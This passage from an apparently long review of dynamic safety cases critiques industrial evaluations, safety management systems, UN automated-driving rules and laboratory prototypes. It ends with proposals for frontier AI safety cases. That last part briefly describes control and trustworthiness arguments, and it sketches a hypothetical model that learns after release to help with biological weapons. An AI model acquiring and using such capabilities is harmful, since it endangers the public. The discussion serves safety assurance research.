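| Portability | 0.30 to 0.30 | 0 to 0 | 0.33 to 0.83 | 0 to 0 | 12.5 |
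| Data traceability | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.38 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 26.8 |

Regan and colleagues overstate the results when they conclude that these demonstrate a positive impact on dependability. The companies were partners in the project and scored their own systems, knowing which scores were meant to show the benefit of the DDI. Some scores were also predictions. Siemens said it was "expecting" the large rise in efficiency, which accounts for more than half of the total gain in that row. Without Siemens, the average gain would be 22 points.

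The reliability figures are also inconsistent. The Siemens score falls from 0.75 to 0.63, which would make the average gain 2.5 points instead of 7. Even if the two Siemens scores were printed in the wrong order, the average gain would be 8.5.

More importantly, none of the measures covered harm to people. The standards offer measures of freedom from risk, but the partners selected only economic ones. The evaluation is reasonable evidence that engineers at four companies expected DDIs to help with their work, particularly with tracing data and saving effort. It does not show that the resulting systems were safer, or that machines from different makers could evaluate each other's certificates correctly. Reich and colleagues' platooning study does not show this either, because it demonstrates how to engineer the certificates and reports no driving trials.

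### Dynamic modular safety cases

*Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) goes further than ConSerts by proposing that software reassemble the safety argument itself when a system reconfigures.

One example is a factory with two transport robots that can share services. Mapping obstacles requires a distance sensor, an obstacle detector and a map generator. Engineers write a separate module of the safety case for each of these services, with evidence about how often it fails. The module for the complete mapping service refers to these modules through "away goals", GSN boxes that cite a claim in another module. If the robot starts using a different distance sensor, software redirects the corresponding away goal to the new sensor's module, then checks whether each module's assumptions match the guarantees in the other modules.

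Suppose the three services fail 20, 30 and 10 times per million hours and the limit for the mapping service is 80. The total is 60, so the configuration is acceptable. If the first robot's distance sensor breaks and the second robot's sensor fails 50 times per million hours, using it instead would raise the total to 90, so the software would reject the replacement.

With one service of each kind from either robot, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. Mirzaei and colleagues say that even this small example has 20, the number of ways to choose three services from six, but that includes useless choices, such as two distance sensors and a map generator with no obstacle detector. Their general point still holds, because ten robots would give 1,000 configurations.

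Reassembling the argument, rather than giving only a yes-or-no answer, would let an engineer read afterwards why the software accepted a configuration. But Mirzaei and colleagues assume that the argument for each basic service stays valid whatever the service connects to. If one robot borrows another's distance sensor, the readings arrive by radio and describe distances from the other robot. The sum of failure rates leaves out delayed messages and mistakes in converting positions unless engineers have written a module for them. Mirzaei and colleagues also left to future work the automatic check that the modules' contracts are compatible.

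### A shared vocabulary

Two trucks can match one's demand with the other's guarantee only if their makers define the terms the same way. A guarantee that a speed reading is "at most 2 km/h too high" might apply to every reading or to 99 per cent of them, and it might not cover icy roads. An industry therefore has to agree on the services that machines offer each other, the safety properties of each service, and how to state their limits. It also needs a common protocol for exchanging and evaluating certificates.

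Farming started with an advantage because manufacturers already shared a standard communication system and standard interfaces for functions such as steering. These interfaces specify the command for turning a tractor, but not how likely the tractor is to turn without one. The ODE format does not solve this problem either, because two companies can use it to exchange fault trees but could still define a speed error differently.

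Progress has been slow. Schneider et al. wrote in 2024 that the need for shared formats and protocols was still a significant obstacle. Without enough information from its partners, a machine must assume the worst case, which removes much of the benefit of cooperating.

### Interactions that nobody specified

Because a ConSert covers only situations that engineers foresaw, every condition can be true while the combination is dangerous. In the platoon, suppose the wheel-speed sensors have failed and the leader's driven wheels start to spin on ice. An engine-based estimate could then overstate the truck's speed, which is the dangerous kind of error. The follower would get a warning only if the check for a "healthy" estimate could detect wheelspin.

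Schneider and his co-authors want one system in each group to take responsibility for the whole, as the follower does here. That system's maker must then analyse the combination's hazards, so at least someone looks for such interactions. But they also expect machines to belong to several groups at once. A truck could follow one vehicle in a platoon while cooperating with another that is trying to overtake. If the platoon requires a short gap and the overtaking vehicle needs room to pull in, someone must decide in advance which group has priority.

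A yes-or-no check also treats a radio delay of 299 milliseconds as acceptable and one of 301 as unacceptable. If the delay kept crossing the limit, the trucks could repeatedly form and break up the platoon, which might be more dangerous than either state. Engineers could require the delay to stay low for some time before the trucks resume. Schneider and his co-authors suggest investigating certificates that can calculate with probabilities, but these would be harder for an assessor to check.

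### Trusting another maker's certificate

The follower relies on a guarantee that its own maker did not check. The leader's maker has a commercial reason to offer the better guarantee, and its assessor may have been less strict than the follower's. The message could also come from a truck with modified software or from an attacker. DDIs can include the level of trust in whoever issued the information, but the follower's maker still has to decide how much trust is enough. If suppliers hide the details of their evidence, the maker has less to base that decision on.

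A certificate can also become wrong after an honest assessment. If records from thousands of trucks showed that the leader's reported speed was often 3 km/h too high, the Boolean functions would not change, and the leader would keep offering the 2 km/h guarantee as long as its sensors passed their health checks. ConSerts make the choice between guarantees dynamic, but each guarantee still depends on the snapshot assumption.

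Maintaining the DDI is meant to deal with this. Schneider and colleagues propose a central registry where companies could check DDIs and learn of changes that affect their own systems. To correct the speed guarantee, however, someone would first have to compare it with operating data, as in the 2015 proposal for dynamic safety cases. The maker would then have to withdraw the certificate from every truck carrying it, including any out of radio contact.

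### Developments since 2023

Research has moved from single certificates towards combining them with other runtime models. SESAME, an EU-funded project on groups of robots, developed executable DDIs. CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, describes these as carrying models of hazards, their causes and possible corrective actions. SafeDrones (Aslansefat et al., 2022), an early prototype, assesses a drone's reliability and risk during flight. SESAME researchers have also used ConSerts to connect several such models on a group of drones, and tested the combination in search-and-rescue scenarios.

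Fraunhofer IESE has written an online book to make ConSerts easier for engineers to adopt. According to its introduction, *Overture*, people had previously learned about the approach mainly from scientific papers.

In a 2024 paper, Schneider and his co-authors use ConSerts to assess what a system can currently do, and they assess the risk around it separately. If a camera's software became less certain about what was in view, for example, the system could lower its estimate of its own abilities and increase the gap between vehicles in a platoon. In many cases this uncertainty is so high that the system would react too often, so they suggest combining the estimates from several moments.

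They consider ConSerts easier to build to a high safety standard than the risk assessment, because engineers can develop them with ordinary methods and the formulas are simple. The risk assessment may need AI models, for which nobody has found equally effective safety measures, so they would keep a conventional safety function as the final safeguard.

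## Safety cases and safety management systems: which keeps assurance current

To discover that a certificate or a safety claim has gone wrong, an organization needs people who collect operating data and have the authority to act on it. Airlines already employ such people within a safety management system (SMS). The FAA's Order 8000.369, which Denney and colleagues quote, defines an SMS as the "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach to managing safety risk" and to making sure that the controls on that risk work. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, devotes an annex of its international standards to safety management, which it wrote after aviation authorities recommended one at conferences in Montréal in 2006 and 2010.

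If every airline has an SMS, it is fair to ask why anyone should also keep the safety case up to date.

### The parts of an SMS

Much of the work starts with hazard reports. Pilots, mechanics and ground staff write down anything that worries them. A pilot might report that the self-taxiing aircraft kept relying on its neural network for several seconds after losing sight of the centreline. The airline adds what it finds in flight recordings and maintenance logs. Managers usually promise not to punish honest mistakes, because staff would otherwise stop reporting them.

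A safety analyst then assesses what harm the hazard could cause and how likely that harm is, and places the hazard in a severity-probability matrix. The rating usually determines how senior a manager has to be to accept the risk. If the risk is too high, the organization assigns someone to reduce it by a deadline.

Performance monitoring shows whether the fix worked. The airline might count late disengagements per 1,000 taxi operations and compare the figure with a target. Auditors check whether staff follow the airline's procedures and whether those procedures achieve anything. It is easy to check only the paperwork and neglect the results, as the former railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry.

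The remaining part is management of change. Before the airline adds an airport, rewrites a checklist or installs new software, it must assess how the change could affect safety. This is the part of an SMS closest to Kelly and McDermid's method for tracing changes through a safety case, but the analyst may not know which safety claims depend on what is changing. ASCOS, a European aviation research project, addressed this with a method that builds a safety argument for approving a change as it moves from concept into service.

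Management of change also works only if somebody proposes a change. Crews who let the aircraft stray a little further from the centreline each month propose nothing, and they are unlikely to file a hazard report about something they consider normal. Management of change and hazard reporting, the two parts of the SMS that should catch practical drift, can therefore both miss it.

### How an SMS differs from a safety case

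An SMS concerns an organisation, whereas a safety case concerns a system. Most of the other differences follow from this.

| | SMS | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages risk | Whether a system is safe enough for a given use |
| Product | Decisions, assigned tasks, records and trends | An argument with its evidence |
| Owner | Senior management, often at the operator | The organisation that creates the risk, often with the manufacturer's evidence |
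| What prompts action | A report, a missed target, an audit finding or a proposed change | A milestone or a design change; in a dynamic safety case, a breached threshold too |
| What it can miss | Problems that nobody reports, and design assumptions that nobody in the organisation knows about | Hazards that the authors left out, and data that never reaches them |

A well-run airline can operate a badly designed aircraft for years without finding out, because its staff may not know what the designers assumed. A good safety case is also little help if the operator ignores the limits in it. The Nimrod's managers had records of fuel leaks and a safety case that listed the fire hazard, but they did too little to connect the two.

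The gap between a safety case and a safety management system (SMS) is widest when different companies own them. In civil aviation, the airline runs its own SMS, but the manufacturer knows the design best. *Developing a Safety Management System for the Automated Vehicle Industry* (Wichner, Wishart and colleagues, 2024) notes that proposed SMS frameworks for self-driving vehicles borrow heavily from aviation even though the two industries differ in many ways. One difference is that a robotaxi company may both write the driving software and run the fleet, which could narrow the gap. The gap is harder to close for privately owned cars, because the owner has no SMS and the manufacturer has to learn about problems from cars it has already sold.

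### One weak barrier, with and without a link

Suppose an airline's self-taxiing aircraft lose sight of the centreline 40 times in three months. Perception failover, the barrier that should then disengage the neural network, fails 18 times. Emergency braking stops the aircraft every time, so none leaves the runway. The barrier failed in a quarter of its tests before approval, so about 10 failures in 40 would be expected. If that rate were right, the chance of 18 or more failures would be about 1 in 200.

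With only an SMS, the airline would probably notice the problem, because crews report sudden stops. But the analyst might leave the risk rating unchanged because no aircraft has left the runway. The airline would ask the airport to repaint the markings, and a manager would close the report once sudden stops became rarer. The new paint would help by reducing how often the aircraft needs the barrier, but it wouldn't change how often the barrier fails. Nobody would have checked what else depends on the barrier, and other airlines with the same aircraft might not hear about the problem for some time.

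With only a safety case, an engineer at the manufacturer can trace the barrier's test results up to the claim about runway excursions in a few minutes, but has no reason to, because the airline holds the record of the 18 failures. Even if a complaint reaches the engineer, they can correct the argument but cannot order crews to slow down or stop using the function.

Engineers could link the two by attaching an indicator to the claim about the barrier, such as "no more than 14 failures in 40 demands". A barrier as good as the tests suggested would breach this limit about 5 per cent of the time. The fifteenth failure would open a report in the airline's SMS that already identified the claim in doubt. The airline could then suspend the function on wet evenings while the manufacturer recalculated the risk. If the barrier now fails 45 per cent of the time instead of 25, excursions caused by obscured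 markings are 1.8 times as likely.

If the new risk is above the target for excursions, the airline should stop using the function. If it is within the target, Denney and colleagues recommend improving the weak barrier and reallocating the safety targets, while keeping the barriers that perform well at their current level. Either way, the SMS has to assess the repair as a change, and the report should stay open until the safety case matches the aircraft again.

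Linking safety cases to safety management systems could discourage reporting, though. Staff report freely because they trust the airline to protect them. If an authority could suspend an approval because of their reports, some might keep quiet. Engineers can reduce this risk by taking indicators from recorded data wherever possible, but recordings will not show everything a mechanic notices.

### Which of the two should stay current

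In conventional civil aviation, the SMS keeps operations safe and the approval documents record what the authority accepted. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* explains that operators track hazards and measure safety performance as part of the SMS. The people who find a problem can usually act on it without reopening a long argument. This arrangement also suits the traditional view that a sound safety argument should seldom change.

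An SMS can allow risk to drift from the level the authority approved. If the airline sets each year's target from the previous year's results, every year can look acceptable while the risk moves further from that level.

Others want the safety case itself to be the live record. Haddon-Cave's Risk Case is the clearest example. The UK Government's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, also covers how to maintain a case throughout an aircraft's life. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006) applies a similar idea to European air traffic control by separating a "unit safety case", which covers continuing daily operations, from the safety cases that organisations write for individual projects.

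However, keeping a safety case up to date requires collecting data, and an organisation without an SMS would have to build most of one to do this. British military aviation regulations require both a safety case and an air safety management system.

Denney and Pai want to connect the safety case and the safety management system (SMS) through indicators tied to parts of the safety case. Their framework has to show how much the risk has changed, which safety measures an operator could relax without making things worse, and what to change in the system and the safety case to keep them consistent. Their 2024 paper deals mainly with measuring the change in risk. They say that using the framework in practice will require making it work with existing SMS infrastructure and thinking carefully about who is responsible for monitoring, measurement and assurance.

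The NASA slides use "operational SMS" to mean a collection of indicators, each attached to part of the assurance case. The FAA defines an SMS much more broadly, to include policies and procedures across a whole organisation. A collection of indicators doesn't include an accountable manager or a way to report hazards.

British proposals for self-driving vehicles divide the work more concretely. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs* proposes that a regulator set the minimum monitoring for every vehicle, and that the manufacturer use its vehicle safety case to specify any further monitoring its own arguments need. The SMS separately helps to show what the manufacturer is able to do. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering company, also describes a monitoring phase after approval, in which data from vehicles in service helps to validate the safety case's assumptions and identify problems that need fixing.

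Combining the safety case with the safety management system (SMS) seems the best of these options for a system whose behaviour is hard to predict. The safety case provides a basis for choosing what to measure, and the SMS supplies the data and people who can act. For an ordinary pump in a well-understood plant, a good SMS and an occasional review of the safety case may be enough.

### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

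Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that safety cases are a good foundation at all. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people writing a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe, whereas a hazard analyst asks how it could cause harm. Leveson wants engineers to ask this while they can still change the design. She also points out that there is little evidence that safety cases work.

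The same bias could affect updates. A team that wrote an optimistic argument might read the 18 barrier failures optimistically too, by stressing that the brakes worked every time.

One reply is that this bias comes from wanting approval, so it also affects engineers who follow a standard and managers who rate risks in an SMS. An explicit argument at least gives a sceptical reader specific claims to challenge. Engineers can also build such challenges into the method, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy do when they ask what could defeat each box in the diagram. This is a good answer only if someone independent writes the challenges.

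Supporters have less to say about the lack of evidence that safety cases work, since the fall in British offshore accidents could have had other causes. The evidence for safety management systems is not clearly better. Matthew Thomas's *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, found little high-quality evidence on whether they work.

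Leveson thinks safety work continues after approval. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), she proposes recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and checking them during operation. Denney and Pai want something similar, but her approach starts from a search for hazards and does not need a safety case. Someone who accepted her criticism could therefore still link operating data to design assumptions without making an argument that the system is safe.

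### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, approved rules for automated driving that require manufacturers to have both a safety management system and a safety case. The rules come in two versions. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 applies to countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States, and each country must write it into its own law. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

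Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries have objected by then. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives them six months from 30 July 2026 to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the rules' entry into force about a month away, which was too early for this regulation.

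Both versions grew out of the same drafting work. The main duties on a manufacturer are as follows.

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| SMS | Run a safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life cycle and passes an audit |
| Testing | Use simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that the test environments are credible |
| Safety case | Show that the system can perform the whole driving task without unreasonable risk |
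| Monitoring | Keep checking performance after deployment and report it |

The driving system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", a standard that leaves a lot to judgement, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the SMS, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

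The combination has some precedent in the European Union's existing rules on automated driving, which provide for an SMS, an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept and the reporting of data from vehicles in use. The UN rules add an explicit requirement for a safety case.

The draft does not necessarily connect the safety case to the SMS. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), in which the American road safety regulator sought views on the draft, lists the SMS, the safety case and monitoring as separate items. A manufacturer could do well on all three and still have nobody checking which claim in the safety case a crash contradicts. Much will depend on what approval authorities look for.

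Guidance for those authorities went to WP.29 for its November 2026 session. A draft passage on GlobalAutoRegs requires the authority to verify that a manufacturer's safety policy covers its objectives, the risks over the system's life cycle, the organisation's structure, its commitment to safety and how it involves staff. These checks are sensible, but they concern the organisation, so an authority could be satisfied with every one of them and know nothing about how well the vehicle drives.

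A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would change another passage, on safety assurance, the part of an SMS that deals with whether safety measures work. It would delete "evidence-based" from the description and change the purpose from ensuring that safety measures remain effective to monitoring their effectiveness. Read literally, the new wording would let a company follow the guidance by recording that a safety measure was getting worse, without fixing it.

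The drafters are already planning amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed more consistent provisions for SMS audits in October 2026, along with an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The recovery plan would fill an important gap, because a faulty software update could affect thousands of vehicles on the same day.

The Commission also presented research on safety indicators, which it wants to use in both safety cases and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the results, which come from a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator, distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. But the dataset records human drivers, and software that reacts faster than a person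 might follow more closely at the same risk. Manufacturers would therefore need to test the indicator again on automated vehicles before tying it to a claim in a safety case.

Japan has raised a different problem. Some manufacturers use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decisions, and investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure of such a model or find its root cause. They could still correct a claim about how often the vehicle fails, but it would be much harder to decide which of the claims supporting it was wrong, or to show that a repair had worked.

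## How far dynamic safety cases have been built and tested

Researchers have tried dynamic safety cases mainly in simulations and laboratories. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications "remain scarce". They study collaborative robots, or cobots, which share a workspace with people. They ask what engineers can monitor on a cobot, assess from the data, and then update in the safety case.

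The same claim can be easy to monitor and much harder to assess. Suppose a safety case claims that a robot arm never presses on a worker hard enough to injure them. Engineers can continuously monitor the current in the arm's motors, but it measures the force only indirectly, and the same force could bruise a hand or damage an eye. Buysse and her co-authors use cobot standards to structure the argument and choose safety indicators. They offer a first set of argument patterns and propose adding a digital twin, a software model that follows the state of the real robot. Their work offers designs for a dynamic safety case but does not measure how well one works.

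### Monitoring a rover from the ground

NASA's Troupe project, which aims to develop a fleet of rovers that map unknown terrain together, has run its monitors on real hardware. Each rover needs to know its own position, or it may hit an obstacle or get stuck. The position sensor is noisy, so a program called a Kalman filter smooths the readings, but a few wildly wrong readings can make the filter's estimate inaccurate. Sljivo and colleagues drew a bow-tie diagram for this hazard with two controls that catch such readings. They initially estimated that each control would catch 99 per cent of them.

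They used the bow tie to choose what to count, such as the position errors the software detected. They then wrote the requirements in a restricted form of English, which a NASA tool called FRET translates into logic. Two other tools, Copilot and R2U2, turned the requirements into monitoring programs that run on the rover and send their results to ground-control screens.

The test used one rover, which stood still on a table for a minute before the researchers moved it around, took it off the table and put it back. Copilot's monitor recorded violations when the position and speed estimates were implausible. R2U2 detected drops in the quality of the position signal at times when the rover moved, but the quality never became critical after start-up.

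The monitors worked in a short laboratory test, but it was far too small to check the 99 per cent estimate. To be 95 per cent confident that a control catches at least 99 per cent of bad readings, the team would need to test it on about 300 of them, even if it caught every one. They would also need a separate record of the rover's true position to count the misses.

The data also appeared only on the ground-control screens. Sljivo and his co-authors leave embedding it in the assurance case for future work. An operator who saw a violation would still have to open the assurance case and work out which claims it affected.

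### Estimating the risk of a collision while a car drives

In *ReSonAte* (2021), Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Vanderbilt University turn monitor readings into a current estimate of risk. Their example is a simulated self-driving car in which a neural network chooses the path from camera images. The threats in their bow-tie diagram are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in the car's way. The first barrier is the neural network's ability to slow the car, and the second is radar-based automatic emergency braking.

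The chance that each barrier works depends on the conditions. The neural network does worse if a camera is blurred or blocked, or if the images are unlike its training data. The emergency braking does worse in heavy rain. To measure the first barrier, the researchers ran 300 simulations. If it fails k times in n runs with a blocked camera, they estimate its chance of working with a blocked camera as

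1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2)

This method adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the counts, the usual remedy when there are few results. When several conditions occur together, the researchers multiply the separate estimates and divide by the barrier's overall chance of working, once for each condition after the first. Suppose the barrier works 90 per cent of the time overall, but 80 per cent of the time with a blocked left camera and 80 per cent with a blurred right one. With both faults, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.9, or 71 per cent.

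This shortcut avoids simulating every combination of conditions, but it assumes that the conditions are independent. If they are not, it can give impossible answers. For example, two favourable conditions with estimates of 96 per cent each would give the same barrier a 102 per cent chance of working.

The researchers tested the risk estimate on 608 simulated runs, in which the car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute. Their changing estimate fitted the results better than a fixed rate of 0.83, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. This is very strong evidence that the changing estimate contains useful information, but in a typical run it gave the observed number of collisions only about 5 per cent more probability than the fixed rate did.

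The comparison favored the fixed rate in one respect, because the researchers calculated that rate from the same collisions it had to predict. But they may also have used data from a few of the test scenes in the barrier estimates, which would make the new method look better than it is. The new method also tended to overestimate the risk when it predicted more than one collision a minute.

The simulated car had a collision every 72 seconds, which produced plenty of data, but Hartsell and his co-authors acknowledge that random simulations of a better system would seldom produce the rare failures they need. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, stores the risk estimates in lookup tables that the software consults while the car drives. The software fills these tables beforehand from calibration data, so the estimates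 respond to rain or a blocked camera, but the software doesn't learn from operating data. If real pedestrians were harder to detect than simulated ones, the tables would stay wrong. The 2021 paper lists correcting the estimates from operating data as future work.

Monitoring also takes time. The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that feed it lengthened each processing cycle from 24 milliseconds to 217. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3 metres in 217 milliseconds. Engineers would need to speed up the monitors or run them separately from the steering software.

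The collision tests show that the estimate can predict crashes, but not that using it prevents them. In a second simulation, an underwater vehicle's fault detector prompted it to redistribute its thrust when a thruster lost efficiency. The risk estimate only reflected these events. The estimated chance of a collision rose to 25 per cent after the fault and fell to 15 per cent after the vehicle responded.

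*Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a Vanderbilt thesis, adds the missing step with software that detects when a design assumption has failed, estimates the risk and selects a control action to reduce it. The thesis demonstrates the software on a small remote-controlled car and in the same driving simulator.

### Whether engineers trust computed confidence

Even if software can recompute confidence, the people responsible for safety may not want to rely on the result. For his doctoral thesis at the University of Victoria, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), Simon Diemert interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. They averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, in industries including cars, aviation, defence and rail. He asked about assurance cases in general, not specifically dynamic ones.

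| Finding | Interviewees (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Had used peer review to judge confidence | 19 |
| Had recorded reasons to doubt the argument and tried to answer them | 12 |
| Had used checklists | 9 |
| Had used a numerical method on a real system | 2 |
| Had used performance indicators to judge confidence | 2 or fewer |
| Had a negative opinion of numerical methods | 13 |
| Had a positive opinion of numerical methods | 1 |

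One interviewee said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others worried about explaining a confidence of 86 per cent to a regulator, or about two experts entering different numbers and getting different answers. Still, eight interviewees thought assessing confidence should be mandatory, and another eight would recommend it.

Diemert recruited through his own professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession. But the participants were experienced people who would have to use a dynamic safety case, and six of them already valued assurance cases as "live" models that change with the system. The participants' objections are a problem for the 2015 proposal because it depends on computing current confidence. Its supporters would have to show that the numbers are trustworthy or find another way to express confidence.

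Diemert's alternative, Certus, lets engineers describe their belief in a claim with words such as "high" or "very high". They write rules for how belief propagates up the argument, and a rule can depend on a live indicator or on whether a specific test report is available.

He tried it on gVent, a low-cost ventilator that a team at the University of British Columbia designed during the COVID-19 pandemic. His employer had already written a safety argument for its software. The project had ended with a prototype in 2022, so he had to invent the indicators, the field data and some of the evidence. In his scenario, hospitals may use the ventilator as long as belief in the top claim is at least "high".

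After 90 days, 100 ventilators have run a total of 108,000 hours, and one has run out of memory. This error rate exceeds the warning limit of one per million hours, and belief in the top claim falls to "skeptical". The team tells hospitals to stop using the ventilator or restart it every day. The team then corrects the software, but Certus does not restore belief to "high" until the team has repeated the tests and inspections that the argument relies on.

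The last part is a useful safeguard, because a team in a hurry might otherwise rely on tests of the old software. The warning limit is less convincing. At this rate of use, a single error would keep the fleet above the limit for more than two years, so the rate adds little information beyond the fact that an error has happened. A dangerous fault might still justify such a strict rule.

Diemert carried out the exercise alone in about four hours, and he acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias. The exercise shows that engineers could use the method on a realistic argument, but not that other engineers would choose the same belief levels or that a hospital would be right to act on the result.

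### The missing evidence for safety cases of any kind

These projects add updating to safety cases, whose own benefits are uncertain. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, warns of an "impending crisis" in the field and argues that there is little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve. Habli and Hawkins are not hostile critics, since they have helped develop methods for keeping safety cases up to date.

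They find almost no serious research on whether money spent on a safety case would do more good if spent on another safety activity. The main review they cite relied on published literature and interviews in which people assessed their own practice. They describe reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. The gap is understandable because few companies publish their safety cases, and hardly any would pay to do the same work twice for a controlled experiment.

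Habli and his co-authors want researchers to write down, step by step, how a safety case is supposed to improve safety, and to compare this explanation with rival ones, including some unfavourable to safety cases. Researchers could then look for evidence of the intermediate steps, which are easier to observe than accidents.

One suggested study of aircraft software would compare three options: a structured safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the set of documents that the DO-178C guidelines call for. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out which option helps engineers understand and control the ways software can contribute to hazards. They would also check whether software caused fewer safety events over five years of operation.

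Habli and his co-authors suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for conventional wheel-braking software but could reduce safety events for an aircraft that taxis itself. They have not tested this hypothesis. They would prefer experiments but consider case studies of real industrial projects more practical. They point out that a case study that merely illustrates a method can explain it but can't show how well it works elsewhere. The gVent exercise is a case study of this kind.

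One of their ideas is that safety cases may work largely because writing them makes engineers think harder about their systems. If so, a dynamic safety case could lose part of that benefit when software rewrites the argument automatically. It might still be worthwhile if it sent engineers back to the argument whenever the data looked wrong, as the 2015 rule for inspecting evidence does.

### From an updated argument to fewer accidents

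The projects with reported tests show different parts of the process working.

| Project | Setting | What software recomputed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troupe | One rover in a laboratory | Whether the rover met its requirements | Results appeared on ground-control screens |
| ReSonAte | Simulated car | The expected collision rate | Researchers compared it with actual collisions |
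| gVent | Invented field data | Belief in the top claim | An imagined team warned hospitals |
| ENTRUST | Simulated underwater vehicle and trading system | Which configurations met the requirements | The controller changed the configuration |

None of the four compares harm with and without a dynamic safety case. ENTRUST comes closest by comparing adaptive and fixed vehicles, but the benefit came from the controller, not the updated argument. Neither the DEIS scores nor the calculation for the taxiing aircraft shows whether a dynamic safety case reduces harm, because the scores measured expected benefits and the calculation used illustrative numbers.

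Recomputing a safety argument prevents an accident only if the data reveal the danger in time, a person or program with the authority to act does so, and the action reduces the risk. On American Airlines Flight 903, for example, the display reset did not reduce the risk.

Even the technical parts are rarely complete. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* addresses two of the four steps in the 2015 proposal: identifying sources of uncertainty and analysing the data. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that runtime methods are generally not strongly linked to design-time verification, and that methods for updating confidence do not themselves automate rewriting the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that a continuous stream of data could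 overload the people and tools handling it, and that no common standards exist for managing it.

Directly measuring whether dynamic safety cases reduce accidents would be very difficult. Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway once in a million taxi operations, and a dynamic safety case would halve that rate. Researchers would need nearly 50 million operations with the dynamic case, and as many without it, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

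An exercise with planted faults would be more practical. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same simulated fleet and operating data, but give only one group a safety case linked to the data. They could then weaken a barrier without telling either group, and measure how long each group took to notice, whether it found the right cause, and whether it restricted the fleet before an accident. Some runs should contain no fault, because otherwise a group that grounds the fleet at every false alarm would look safer.

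## Proposals for updating safety cases for frontier AI

AI safety researchers took up safety cases despite the shortage of evidence about what they achieve. In 2023 several researchers called on developers of frontier AI to show that their systems were safe, but did not specify what the evidence should look like. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, proposed that developers write safety cases. In each one, the developer would argue that a set of AI systems, together with the people and software around it, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

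*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* divides the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. An inability argument holds that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it, just as an infant could not steal the diamond. A control argument relies on safeguards, as when the robber is in jail. A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could do harm but reliably will not, like a robber who is able to steal the diamond but does not. A deference argument relies on the judgement of a credible AI adviser, much as one might rely on the head of a security service who vouches for the diamond's safety.

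In their standard form, the inability and trustworthiness arguments include the claim that whatever evaluators found before release will stay true while the system is in use. This makes the snapshot assumption explicit, so an assessor can challenge it. The assumption is hard to defend. Clymer and his co-authors imagine a model that cannot help with biological weapons when it is released, then learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out the missing steps.

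### What would trigger a revision

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a living document. The developer starts it during design, uses it to find gaps in the safeguards, and keeps it up to date after release.

The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, began its own safety case programme in 2024. *Safety cases at AISI* explains that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available at the time. AISI planned to publish "sketches" of parts of such cases so that researchers could look for gaps in the arguments and missing evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that included AISI staff, then set out a detailed argument that a model is not capable enough to add unacceptably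 to the risk of cyberattacks. This account does not cover a further preprint, *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, which appeared in December 2024.

| Proposal | What triggers a revision | What people monitor | Who decides | What happens if the case fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Evidence against the case, or the end of the approved period | The system's capabilities, and how users and the AI behave | Outside auditors, with regulators deciding on extensions | The auditors revoke the certificate |
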